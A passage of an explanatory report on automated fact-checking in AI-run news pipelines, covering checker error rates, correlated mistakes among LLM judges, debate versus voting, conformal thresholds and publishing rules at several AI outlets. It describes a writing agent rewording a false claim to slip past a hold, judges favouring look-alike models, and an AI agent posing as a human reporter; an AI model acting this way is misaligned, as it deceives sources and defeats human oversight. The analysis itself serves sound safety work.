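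Small differences between scores mean little. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 supposed errors, and both judged 38 percent to be mistakes in the benchmark or open to debate. They conclude that such flaws could explain gaps of less than about five points. SkillCheck's gains on AVeriTeC are all smaller than that, but it improved results across four models and a second set of claims, which makes the gains more likely to be real.

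A test on the pipeline's own drafts is a better guide, but it has to be large. If people label one day's 1,000 claims and the checker catches 24 of the 30 wrong ones, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 10 to 37 percent. Narrowing that range takes several hundred wrong claims, which means labelling at least ten days of output. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones the pipeline makes.

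### Claims for which no evidence exists yet

The minutes of a council vote may not appear for days. Until then, the only evidence may be the recording that the article is based on. In that case, better searching won't help, because no second document exists yet.

When the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, the right verdict is "not enough evidence", but models often fail to give it when they have related material. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this with 65 such claims, using Wikipedia as the evidence. Their small Qwen model gave the right verdict on 49 of them when it could search only about 50 passages, most of which were unrelated to the claim. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it was right on 14. This larger search found pages on the right subject, and the model treated them as proof. Of its 51 errors, 48 were verdicts that the claim was supported or refuted.

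Completely irrelevant passages caused much less trouble. In a second study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), four open models that received only passages written for other claims gave a firm verdict on at most 14 percent of the claims they were checking.

Breaking news is more like the Wikipedia case. A search for the Tucson vote on Tuesday night would find plenty about the contract, including Monday's preview and perhaps a staff recommendation to approve it, but not the result. A model relying on these documents could easily mark as refuted the correct claim that the council rejected the contract. Comparing dates would prevent some of these errors, because a document published before an event can't confirm or refute its outcome.

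DeVerna and colleagues note that they didn't test newly emerging claims and that models may do worse on them. The closest measurement is SkillCheck's open-web test, which excluded every document published after the claim. Qwen had the best result, 62.9 percent. But the claims came from fact-checking organisations, so they were probably not much like those in a council report.

If a claim has no second source yet, the article can still name the first, for example "according to the city's video of the meeting". The pipeline should also keep a list of these claims and recheck them when the meeting's minutes are published.

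### Why most flags are false alarms

How useful a checker's flags are depends on how many claims were wrong to begin with. If *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

Share of flags that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

In the invented pipeline, 3 percent of the claims are wrong. If a checker misses 20 percent of those and flags 10 percent of the correct claims by mistake, only about one in five of its flags is right. On a benchmark where two-thirds of the claims are false, 94 percent of the same checker's flags would be right. Its flags are less reliable in the pipeline because a much larger share of the claims there is correct, so more of the flags are mistakes.

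Holding every article with a flagged claim would hold about 92 percent of articles if the flags fall at random. Each claim has an 87.9 percent chance of passing, so the chance that all 20 claims in an article pass is 0.879^20, or 7.6 percent. The table compares this with a checker that has the same miss rate but a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Result per day | 10% false alarm rate | 1% false alarm rate |
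|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Correct claims flagged | 97 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 71% |
| Articles held | 46 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Held articles that contain no error | 24 | 5 |
| Articles published | 4 | 25 |
| Wrong claims published | about 0.5 | about 3 |

The lower false alarm rate turns an unusable system into one that publishes half its articles. If a person spent three minutes reviewing each flag, the reviewing time would fall from about six hours a day to less than two. The published articles would be only slightly more accurate. Roughly one in eight would contain an error at either false alarm rate, because the miss rate is the same. In the right-hand column, more wrong claims reach readers only because the pipeline publishes more articles.

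A false alarm rate of 1 percent is demanding because the checker would have to find support for 99 of every 100 correct claims. Pavlíček and colleagues' small model recognised 17 of 21 true AVeriTeC claims when given the annotators' evidence, which would be a false alarm rate of 19 percent. When it had to search for evidence, it recognised 14, which would be a rate of 33 percent. The sample is tiny and the claims were contested, so a strong model checking routine facts should do better, but it would have to improve greatly on these rates to reach 1 percent.

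Even a powerful model may not produce useful flags when errors are rare. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested models on comments from peer reviews of research papers, where 308 of 6,466 comments (4.8 percent) contained a factual error. Given one comment with an error and one without, GPT-5.5 rated the faulty one as more suspicious 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Checking a reviewer's comment against a long technical paper is harder than checking a vote count, but the share of errors is similar to that in the invented pipeline.

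Claims without evidence make the target even harder to meet. Suppose each article contains just one true statement that has not yet appeared anywhere else, such as a remark made at the meeting. A checker that correctly reports "not enough evidence" for each of these statements raises 50 flags a day, one per article. Those flags alone produce a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, and under the simple rule the pipeline would publish nothing.

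## Whether a second AI checker helps

A pipeline can add a second checker to try to catch what the first one misses. In the invented pipeline, 30 of the day's 1,000 claims are wrong, and the first checker misses 20 percent of them, or 6. Suppose a second checker has the same miss rate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The miss rates then multiply to 4 percent, which leaves about 1 wrong claim a day. A third such checker would leave about one every four days.

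But two language models may well rate the same false sentence as plausible. If the second checker also misses 60 percent of the wrong claims the first one missed, 3 or 4 still get published each day.

### What happens to false alarms

A second checker also raises false alarms. Their effect depends on whether one flag is enough to hold a story or both checkers have to agree. In the table, each checker has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. "Shared" means the second checker repeats 60 percent of the first one's misses and 60 percent of its false alarms.

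| Rule | Mistakes | Wrong claims let through | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Articles held, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | | 6 | 97 | 20% | 46 |
| Either can flag | Independent | about 1 | 184 | 14% | nearly all |
| Either can flag | Shared | 3 or 4 | 136 | 16% | 48 or 49 |
| Both must flag | Independent | about 11 | 10 | 66% | 22 |
| Both must flag | Shared | about 8 | 58 | 27% | 40 or 41 |

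If either checker can hold a story, adding a second independent checker nearly doubles the false alarms, and the pipeline publishes almost nothing. Research in the 1990s found a similar problem with human software inspectors. According to *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), pooling the findings of independent readers could raise more false alarms. Requiring both checkers to agree makes the flags more trustworthy but lets more errors through than one checker alone.

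### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had the same hope long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the answer most of them give is used. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

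Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight versions failed. The paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests.

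The versions that failed together often came from different universities. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some critics had misstated their work. They had tested only one problem, and they concluded only that the gain from extra versions may be smaller than the multiplication predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

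### How alike the mistakes of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, versus 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

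This 60 percent doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question, so it differs from the 60 percent in the invented example. The real figure matters most when one model writes and another checks from memory, since the checker will approve any mistake it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). Across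 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the models always fail together. If two checkers have the same error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

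P(second is wrong, given that the first is wrong) = *e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

So when one of these models was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 8 percent expected if their errors were independent. This suggests that the 60 percent in the invented example is realistic, although the models were picking the better response rather than checking facts.

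A task closer to fact-checking is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 such items to nine models from seven families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the number of actual judges:

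*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. However, an operator would need a test set to identify the best model.

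Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so error rates on plain facts should be lower. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

### Changing the model or the prompt

The checker should at least be a different model from the writer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't told who wrote it. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system in which the model that rewrites the summary doesn't vote on whether the summary's claims are true, and the voting models come from other families.

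Choosing another company's model may add little independence. The errors of strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 in Hossain and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. When a pipeline uses models from two companies, as Redazione Zero does, the models' agreement shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

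Strong and weak models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' errors. Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8. But the weak models were also wrong more often, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

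Rewording the prompt makes little difference. Kohli tried new wording, a different order of answers and step-by-step reasoning, but the nine judges were never equivalent to more than 2.2 independent ones. Step-by-step reasoning made their errors slightly more alike. Prompts that ask for different kinds of checking can help more. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a collection of such prompts helped small models find more errors in proofs. But some of the prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs. At that rate, a checker would wrongly flag about 360 of the invented pipeline's 970 correct claims.

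### Hiding the draft's reasoning

A checker that has read the writer's reasoning may accept it too easily. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes opening a new session, pasting in the finished text and asking for a review. This takes about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), while a typical writing session takes 50,000 or more. When Song recalculated the results, a review in a new session scored 28.6 percent on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, compared with 27.1 percent for a review in the original session. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but a new session is still worth using because it takes so few tokens.

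The second checker shouldn't be given the first one's verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a judging model shifted its score towards one it had been shown, even when told to ignore it. In their system, the model that audits a quotation isn't told whether another model offered the quotation as evidence for or against the claim.

### Changing the evidence or the method

Two checkers that receive the same misleading documents can both fail, even if different developers built them. If both receive only Monday's preview of the Tucson vote, they may both reject the correct result. One checker could instead search the city's website while the other works from a recording of the meeting. *Tool-MAD* (2026) similarly has one agent search a collection of documents and another search the web. Since poor retrieval causes many fact-checking errors, adding evidence from a separate source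 will probably prevent more of them than having a second model read the same pages.

Even the same model can be useful as a second checker when it has new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this partly to the narrower task. A model testing one claim can take steps it skipped while writing, such as looking up a specific source or repeating a calculation.

The best evidence that two checkers can fail independently comes from pairing an AI judge with a number-matching program. Singh and Pawar planted wrong numbers in a research agent's notes. The judge missed 28.0 percent of them, and the program missed 8.1 percent. If their failures were independent, both would miss 2.3 percent of the numbers (0.280 × 0.081), which matches the observed rate. The judge missed numbers that looked plausible, while the program probably missed those in a format it couldn't match.

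A program is also less likely than an AI checker to damage correct text. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), an AI audit of research papers corrected 135 of 138 planted errors but made 14 correct items wrong. Using a program to recompute the papers' numbers removed all the planted errors. This works only for claims that a program can recompute or look up.

### What debate adds to a vote

In a *debate*, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or more rounds. In a vote, the system only counts their first answers. A fair test of debate has to compare it with a vote, because asking several agents may help even if they never communicate.

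Choi, Zhu and Li made this comparison in *Debate or Vote* (2025), using five copies of the same model on seven benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all seven benchmarks and the percentage on medical questions, which come closest to fact-checking. The last row gives the best result in each column from nine versions of debate.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen 2.5 7B, medicine | Llama 3.1 8B, medicine |
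|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| Vote of five | 76.9 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| Best debate | 73.8 | 69.9 | 81.6 | 80.2 |

On average, voting did better than every version of debate. On medicine, debate raised Qwen's score by about two points and lowered Llama's by about the same amount.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight and adds to that weight whenever another agent chooses the answer. If all the agents begin with 60 percent of their weight on the right answer, about 60 percent of the answers they hear will be right, so the weight on the right answer stays at 60 percent on average, though individual debates move towards the truth or away from it. The model assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments. An agent that could recognise a better argument would do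 better, and Choi and colleagues did improve results by giving correct answers more influence.

Debate can also make wrong verdicts look more certain. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three agents with three small models. Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone. After twelve rounds, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. A pipeline that publishes whatever its checkers unanimously approve should therefore count the verdicts they reach before debating.

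Some studies find a small gain from debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred unstated product details. Debate was right 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for a vote using the same number of model calls and 85.7 percent for a single answer.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the closest test to a news pipeline, giving models 300 AVeriTeC claims along with the evidence. A small model judged 186 claims correctly on its own and 196 when five of its runs voted. They also built a "Tribunal", in which two roles propose quotations as evidence, a program checks the wording, an auditor judges what each quotation proves, and the program derives the verdict. By itself, the Tribunal got only 153 to 164 claims right because it declined to decide almost half of them. Using the Tribunal's verdicts where it decided and the single model's elsewhere gave 195 correct, about the same as the vote,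 at a similar cost. Using an auditor from another model family didn't make the Tribunal's errors any more independent of the single model's.

For accuracy alone, the vote is simpler than the Tribunal and works as well, but only the Tribunal leaves a record of quotations that someone can inspect later. Many debate systems also need a moderator to give the verdict, and *Debating Truth* (2025) found that a model without special training for this role tends to go along with others and struggles with complex claims.

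### When a partly dependent checker is worth its cost

A second checker that misses 60 percent of the errors the first one missed still catches the other 40 percent. In the invented pipeline, that is 2 or 3 more errors a day, or nearly 900 a year. At the prices reported for SkillCheck, checking all 1,000 claims again would cost about $4 to $70 a day. That is roughly $2 to $29 for each extra error caught, less than most publishers would have to pay a person to find one.

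The larger drawback is false alarms. If both checkers have a false alarm rate of 10 percent and either can hold a story, adding the second cuts output from 4 articles a day to 1 or 2. At a rate of 1 percent, output falls only from 25 to about 22, and the share of published articles that contain an error falls from about one in eight to one in fourteen. Most publishers would probably accept that trade. An operator should therefore reduce the first checker's false alarms before adding a second one.

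If false alarms are the main problem, the second checker can review only the claims that the first one flagged, which is 121 checks a day instead of 1,000. When the two checkers make some of the same mistakes, this cuts false alarms from 97 to 58 but lets 2 or 3 more errors through, so it suits claims where a mistake would do little harm. An accusation against a named person should need approval from both checkers.

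Two checkers can both flag a statement and still be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a small trial suggested that a second checker would catch four of five remaining errors. But an audit found that both checkers had wrongly rejected the same 113 statements.

An operator can measure how much two checkers overlap by planting errors in old drafts and counting how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches. With 300 planted errors and a miss rate of 20 percent, the first checker would miss about 60. If the second also missed 36 of those, its true failure rate on claims the first one misses could plausibly be from 47 to 71 percent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a useful second checker from one that repeats nearly all of the first one's mistakes. If the second checker does repeat them, the money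 would be better spent on an exact program or a separate source of evidence.

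## Deciding whether to publish, hold or drop a story

When a checker flags a claim, the pipeline can publish it anyway, cut it, attribute it to a source, hold the story until more evidence arrives, or drop the story. In an ordinary newsroom, an editor chooses. An operator without an editor has to write rules for that choice in advance.

### What to do with a flagged claim

With a miss rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the hypothetical pipeline publishes only about 4 of its 50 articles a day if it holds every flagged article. If it cuts the flagged claims instead, it publishes all 50, each shorter by two or three claims out of 20. The cuts remove 24 of the 30 wrong claims and 97 correct ones. The other 6 errors end up in five or six articles, so about 11 percent of published articles contain an error, compared with roughly 13 percent when flagged articles are held. Cutting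 is therefore at least as accurate per article, but it removes about two true statements from each.

Cutting a flagged claim doesn't work when the story depends on it. If the checker flags the statement that the Tucson council rejected the contract, cutting it leaves nothing to report. Cutting can also make a story worse. If an article reports an accusation and the accused person's denial, and the checker can't find evidence for the denial, cutting only the denial would leave the accusation unanswered. The record for each claim should therefore include whether the story depends on it and which other claims must be kept or cut with it.

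The right choice also depends on what the check found. The examples below are invented.

| Result of the checks | Reasonable decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The quoted words aren't in the source | Cut the quotation | A council member's remark doesn't appear in the minutes |
| A better source contradicts the claim | Correct it and check again | The draft has 5–2 and the minutes have 6–1 |
| The claim has one origin and nothing contradicts it | Attribute it | "According to the city's video of the meeting" |
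| Good sources disagree | Report both figures with their sources | A city memo gives the cost as $1.2 million and the vendor gives $900,000 |
| The main claim has no evidence yet | Hold the story | The search finds only Monday's preview of the vote |
| The main claim is false | Drop the story | The city never issued the press release announcing a signed contract |

Some outlets have written rules like these. The *Editorial Standards* of Carrier Atlas, a small trade site, require an article to acknowledge when sources disagree and not simply pick one number. But they also bar articles from naming source publications in the prose, so the site can't tell readers that a claim comes from one particular newspaper.

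Attributing an accusation to its source also does little to make it safe to publish. The sentence "A local website reported that the council member took a bribe" may be true, but it still spreads the accusation. English and American courts generally treat someone who repeats a defamatory statement as having published it, even if they name the source.

### Stricter limits where an error would do more harm

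A wrong street name and a false accusation of bribery shouldn't have to pass the same test. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *V* the value of publishing it if it is true, and *H* the harm if it is false. Publishing is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pH*, which means:

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If a wrong street name does 9 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline can accept up to a 10 percent chance of error. If a false accusation does 999 times as much harm as a true one does good, the limit is 0.1 percent. These weights are invented. Real ones would be a matter of judgement, but an operator who has to write them down at least has to make that judgement.

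In the invented pipeline, 6 of the 879 claims that pass the checker are wrong, or about 0.7 percent. That error rate is acceptable for the street name but not for the accusation. A second checker that repeats 60 percent of the first one's misses would lower the rate to about 0.4 percent, still four times the limit for accusations. An operator with that limit has to send accusations to a person or leave them out. Carrier Atlas sends them to a person, and its standards bar automatic publication of any story that touches on criminal allegations, indictments or wrongdoing by a named person.

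The pipeline has to identify such a story before it can apply the stricter rule, and a model can misclassify it. For example, a business story about a company's missing money may never use the word "crime". As a safeguard, the pipeline can combine a model's classification with a list of words such as "arrested", "fraud" and "overdose", and apply the stricter rule if either one flags the story. The word list will cause some harmless stories to be held, such as a review of a crime novel, but a needless hold does little damage.

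### Holding a story when nobody will look at it

Without an editor to review it, a held story needs a condition that releases it and a deadline after which the pipeline drops it. For the Tucson vote, the condition could be that the minutes appear on the city's website and confirm the result. The pipeline could look for them every hour until Friday, when the story would no longer be news. If the story is held for a request for comment, the hold could end when a reply arrives or after a fixed time, but the reply would have to go through the checks too.

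An agent must not publish a story just because a deadline has passed. A rule such as "publish in an hour unless someone objects" works only if someone is checking the story during that hour, because otherwise the agent will publish any errors an hour later.

A writing agent can also get a false claim past a hold by rewording it and submitting it again. Suppose a checker misses 20 percent of false claims. If each version had an independent 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passed would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because a checker that has found a contradicting document will often find it again. Still, a pipeline should release a held claim only if the evidence has changed or the new version makes a weaker claim.

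Decisions to hold or drop stories also affect what an outlet covers. A company's press release comes with a document that supports it, while a resident's complaint about the same company may have none. If the pipeline drops most of the complaints and few of the press releases, its coverage will favour companies even if every article is accurate. The operator should therefore keep a list of dropped stories, with the reasons, and review it from time to time.

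### Choosing a threshold with conformal factuality

Most checkers can attach a confidence score to each claim, and the pipeline can remove claims that score too low. But a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of being right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut-off from past results, so that everything left in a text is correct with a probability the operator has chosen. For a news pipeline, the procedure would work like this:

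1. Take a random sample of *n* past drafts, called the *calibration set*. Split them into claims and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Have the checker score every claim.
3. For each draft, write down the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Removing everything up to that score would leave only true claims. A draft without errors gets a zero.
4. Choose α, the share of articles that may still contain an error. Sort the *n* scores from step 3 from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
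5. In each new draft, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and join the rest into a readable text.

With 99 drafts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new draft comes from the same mix as the 99, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90 percent chance that this claim scores at or below the threshold, and then the pipeline removes every false claim in the draft. This holds even if the checker is bad, but a bad checker gives high scores to false claims, which raises the threshold and causes the pipeline to remove more true claims.

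Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, general-knowledge questions and mathematics problems. They could guarantee 80 to 90 percent correctness while keeping most of the original text. That is a modest guarantee for a publisher, since at 90 percent the invented pipeline could still publish five flawed articles a day.

Stronger guarantees need more labelled drafts. A guarantee of 99.5 percent needs at least 199. With only 99, it would require the 100th score, which doesn't exist, so the pipeline would have to remove everything. Even if a publisher removes people from the daily work, it still needs them to label drafts for calibration. At three minutes a claim, labelling even 99 drafts of 20 claims takes 99 hours.

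The guarantee covers only the claims that remain. An empty article satisfies it, and so does one that leaves out the most important fact. "Correct" means correct according to the people who labelled the drafts. If they checked claims only against the cited sources, the guarantee doesn't cover errors in those sources.

Later work addresses two other weaknesses. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* that the guarantee is an average over all subjects. Suppose 80 percent of an outlet's stories are about sport, and 98 percent of those are free of errors, compared with only 58 percent of its other stories. The overall figure is 90 percent, as promised, but people in the other stories get much less protection. The paper's method adapts the guarantee to the subject and openly weakens it where a strong one would remove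 too much text.

The second weakness is that claims depend on one another. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) map which statements in an argument depend on which others, and keep a statement only if the statements it depends on are also kept. They tested this on mathematics, but news stories have the same problem. If the pipeline removes last year's budget figure, the sentence "That is a 12 percent increase" no longer makes sense.

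### Why news strains the guarantee

All of this assumes that new drafts resemble the calibration set, and they often don't because the news has changed. A threshold based on weeks of council meetings and company funding rounds may be far too low during a flood. Early reports of a disaster tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a checker may find several pages supporting a false death toll and give it a high score. Someone who plants a story will also try to make it score well. Replacing the writing model or the checker also changes the drafts or the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies.

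News errors also come in groups. If six articles rely on one wrong police statement, all six may be wrong on the same day. The guarantee can still hold over many months without protecting readers on that day.

Statisticians have ways to adjust when new cases differ from the calibration examples. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to the calibration examples that look most like the new cases. This could help if an outlet started covering more court cases, but not if it covered a flood for the first time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, move the threshold up or down after each result, depending on whether the last prediction was right. A news outlet seldom finds out whether a prediction was right, because few people report errors.

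A more practical approach is to label a few random drafts every day, use them to replace the oldest drafts in the calibration set, and recalculate the threshold. The pipeline could also hold stories on subjects that the set hardly covers, which would be safer but would keep the outlet from reporting many of the most important events.

### What stops a story at four outlets

None of the four outlets below is known to use conformal methods. Their rules are simpler, and each misses a different kind of error.

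| Outlet | What stops a story | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Redazione Zero | A banned subject, or a problem found by the AI verifiers | An error on a permitted subject that the verifiers miss |
| Moj Kraj | A score below the threshold | A false story that scores well on other qualities |
| RuntimeWire | Weak evidence; legal risk sends the story to its founder first | An error unlikely to cause legal trouble |
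| The Wire by Acutus | Apparently only the person who published the stories | Whatever that person accepted |

Redazione Zero, the Italian site without a human checkpoint, has the strictest rules. According to Kahn, its charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice, information about doses, and articles that make a minor identifiable. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, made the rules strictest where his own responsibility is greatest.

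A ban on crime and court news works even when a verifier would miss the error. It would have stopped BNN Breaking's article about the Irish broadcaster's trial and Apple's false headline about Luigi Mangione. It would not have stopped the false report that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but a ban covering any claim about a named person's private life would have. A ban on crime and court news also prevents a general-news site from reporting that a minister is on trial.

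For permitted subjects, the risk of publishing an error depends on how often the verifiers miss one, which is unknown. They have missed at least one, the misread fact-check that led to a correction.

Moj Kraj in Croatia draws on more than 2,000 sources. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores drafts on factors that include neutrality, and Abu-Fadel reports that only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 a day clear the threshold. Rejecting the rest improves accuracy only if the score reflects accuracy. If it mostly measured tone and relevance, the published stories could contain errors as often as the rejected ones.

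If several factors are combined into one score, an inaccurate draft can also pass because it does well on the others. Suppose a draft's score is the average of five factors, and it gets 95 out of 100 on four of them but only 20 on accuracy. Its average is 80, which might well be enough to publish. (These numbers are invented, and Moj Kraj may combine its factors differently.) Accuracy should have its own minimum, which a draft must meet however well it scores on the other factors.

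At RuntimeWire, the AI editor can publish a story without a human reading it if the agents see few legal risks. The founder, Ryan Merket, told Kahn that a story is held "if the evidence is thin", or if the agents can't verify the account or attribute a central fact. These are good reasons to hold a story, but their usefulness depends on whether the agents can hold one that Merket hasn't read, and on how they decide that evidence is thin.

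Ingram reports that RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or 2.3 percent of the 71,796 stories written. Writing that many stories would mean producing more than 930 a day on a budget of about $100 a day, or about 11 cents each, so the total probably includes news items that the agents looked at but never turned into full articles. If so, the 2.3 percent mainly reflects how selective the site is about subjects rather than how strict its gate is.

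Merket has also withdrawn accurate stories because the companies in them asked him to. He told WIRED he did this as a favour, "founder to founder". An accuracy check can't reveal such a decision, so readers can't assume that a missing story was wrong.

The Wire by Acutus seems to have ignored its own detailed automated review. The site published 94 articles between late December 2025 and April 2026, and its web server exposed internal records of how it made them. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found that an AI reviewer scored each article on style, quotations and sources, and gave it a fact-checking status. The reviewer also listed problems and proposed corrections, and a user, presumably a person, resolved them.

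Users took a median of 44 seconds from resolving the first problem to resolving the last, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. They may have read the article before starting, so the whole review may have taken longer, but 44 seconds leaves no time to open the sources between the first problem and the last. The AI reviewer's overall status was "needs_revision" for 42 of the 94 stories, and all 42 were published. That status may date from before the corrections, in which case some of those stories were better than it indicated. However, the records contain no evidence that a bad result could block publication.

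The site's requests for comment were no better as a check. "Michael Chen", who emailed an advocacy group called Encode, was almost certainly an AI agent posing as a reporter. The email gave the finished headline, used loaded language and offered only written questions. Johnston also found that the site had quoted the president of a public relations firm without telling readers that the firm appeared to be running the site. A reviewer that scores quotations only for accuracy would pass that one if the wording was exact. By August, the site had published nothing since Johnston's investigation, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*.

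An outsider can't judge a gate from its description alone. It would help a lot to know how many finished drafts the gate blocked for factual reasons and how many planted errors it caught in a test. An operator could publish both numbers without revealing how the checks work.

### Who answers for a false story

Merket and Salmeri both publicly accept responsibility. Merket told Kahn that a wrong or unfair story is "my problem to fix", and that his responsibility starts with deciding what the system may publish automatically. Salmeri said of his own site, "The decisions are taken by the system; the consequences are borne by me." These statements matter because anyone wronged by a story knows whom to contact or sue. They make stories more accurate only if the possible consequences lead the publisher to pay for better checks.

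The Wire by Acutus named no editors. Responsibility is also unclear when one company's software republishes another's story. The lawsuit over BNN Breaking's article raised this question but did not settle it.

In July 2026, Italy's Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, complained to the communications regulator (AGCOM) and the Ministry of Justice about a site called We News. The site presents 120 AI agents as its staff, including a correspondent for every province. According to Punto Informatico's *L'OdG contro We News, ma è solo la punta dell'iceberg*, the Order objected that We News had not registered as a news publication, had no *direttore responsabile* (the editor whom Italian law holds accountable for a publication), and listed no employment contracts. The Order also argued that the phrase "AI editorial agents" didn't make clear enough that the journalists were software,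 and it raised the possibility of a precautionary seizure of the site.

This was a complaint, not a ruling. The registration argument may also depend on the site's income, because a 2012 law exempts online-only publications that earn no more than €100,000 a year and receive no public subsidies. The owner, AZ Medias Limited, is in Hong Kong, which would make any penalty harder to enforce. Punto Informatico adds that We News is at least fairly open about using AI, while thousands of other sites hide their use of AI behind pseudonyms.

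The journalists' union FNSI made a similar complaint to AGCOM a few days later. *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie* (2026) describes "Martina Fogli", an AI-generated correspondent for the province of Ferrara. She may well belong to We News, since it has correspondents in every province.

### Laws on publishing without human review

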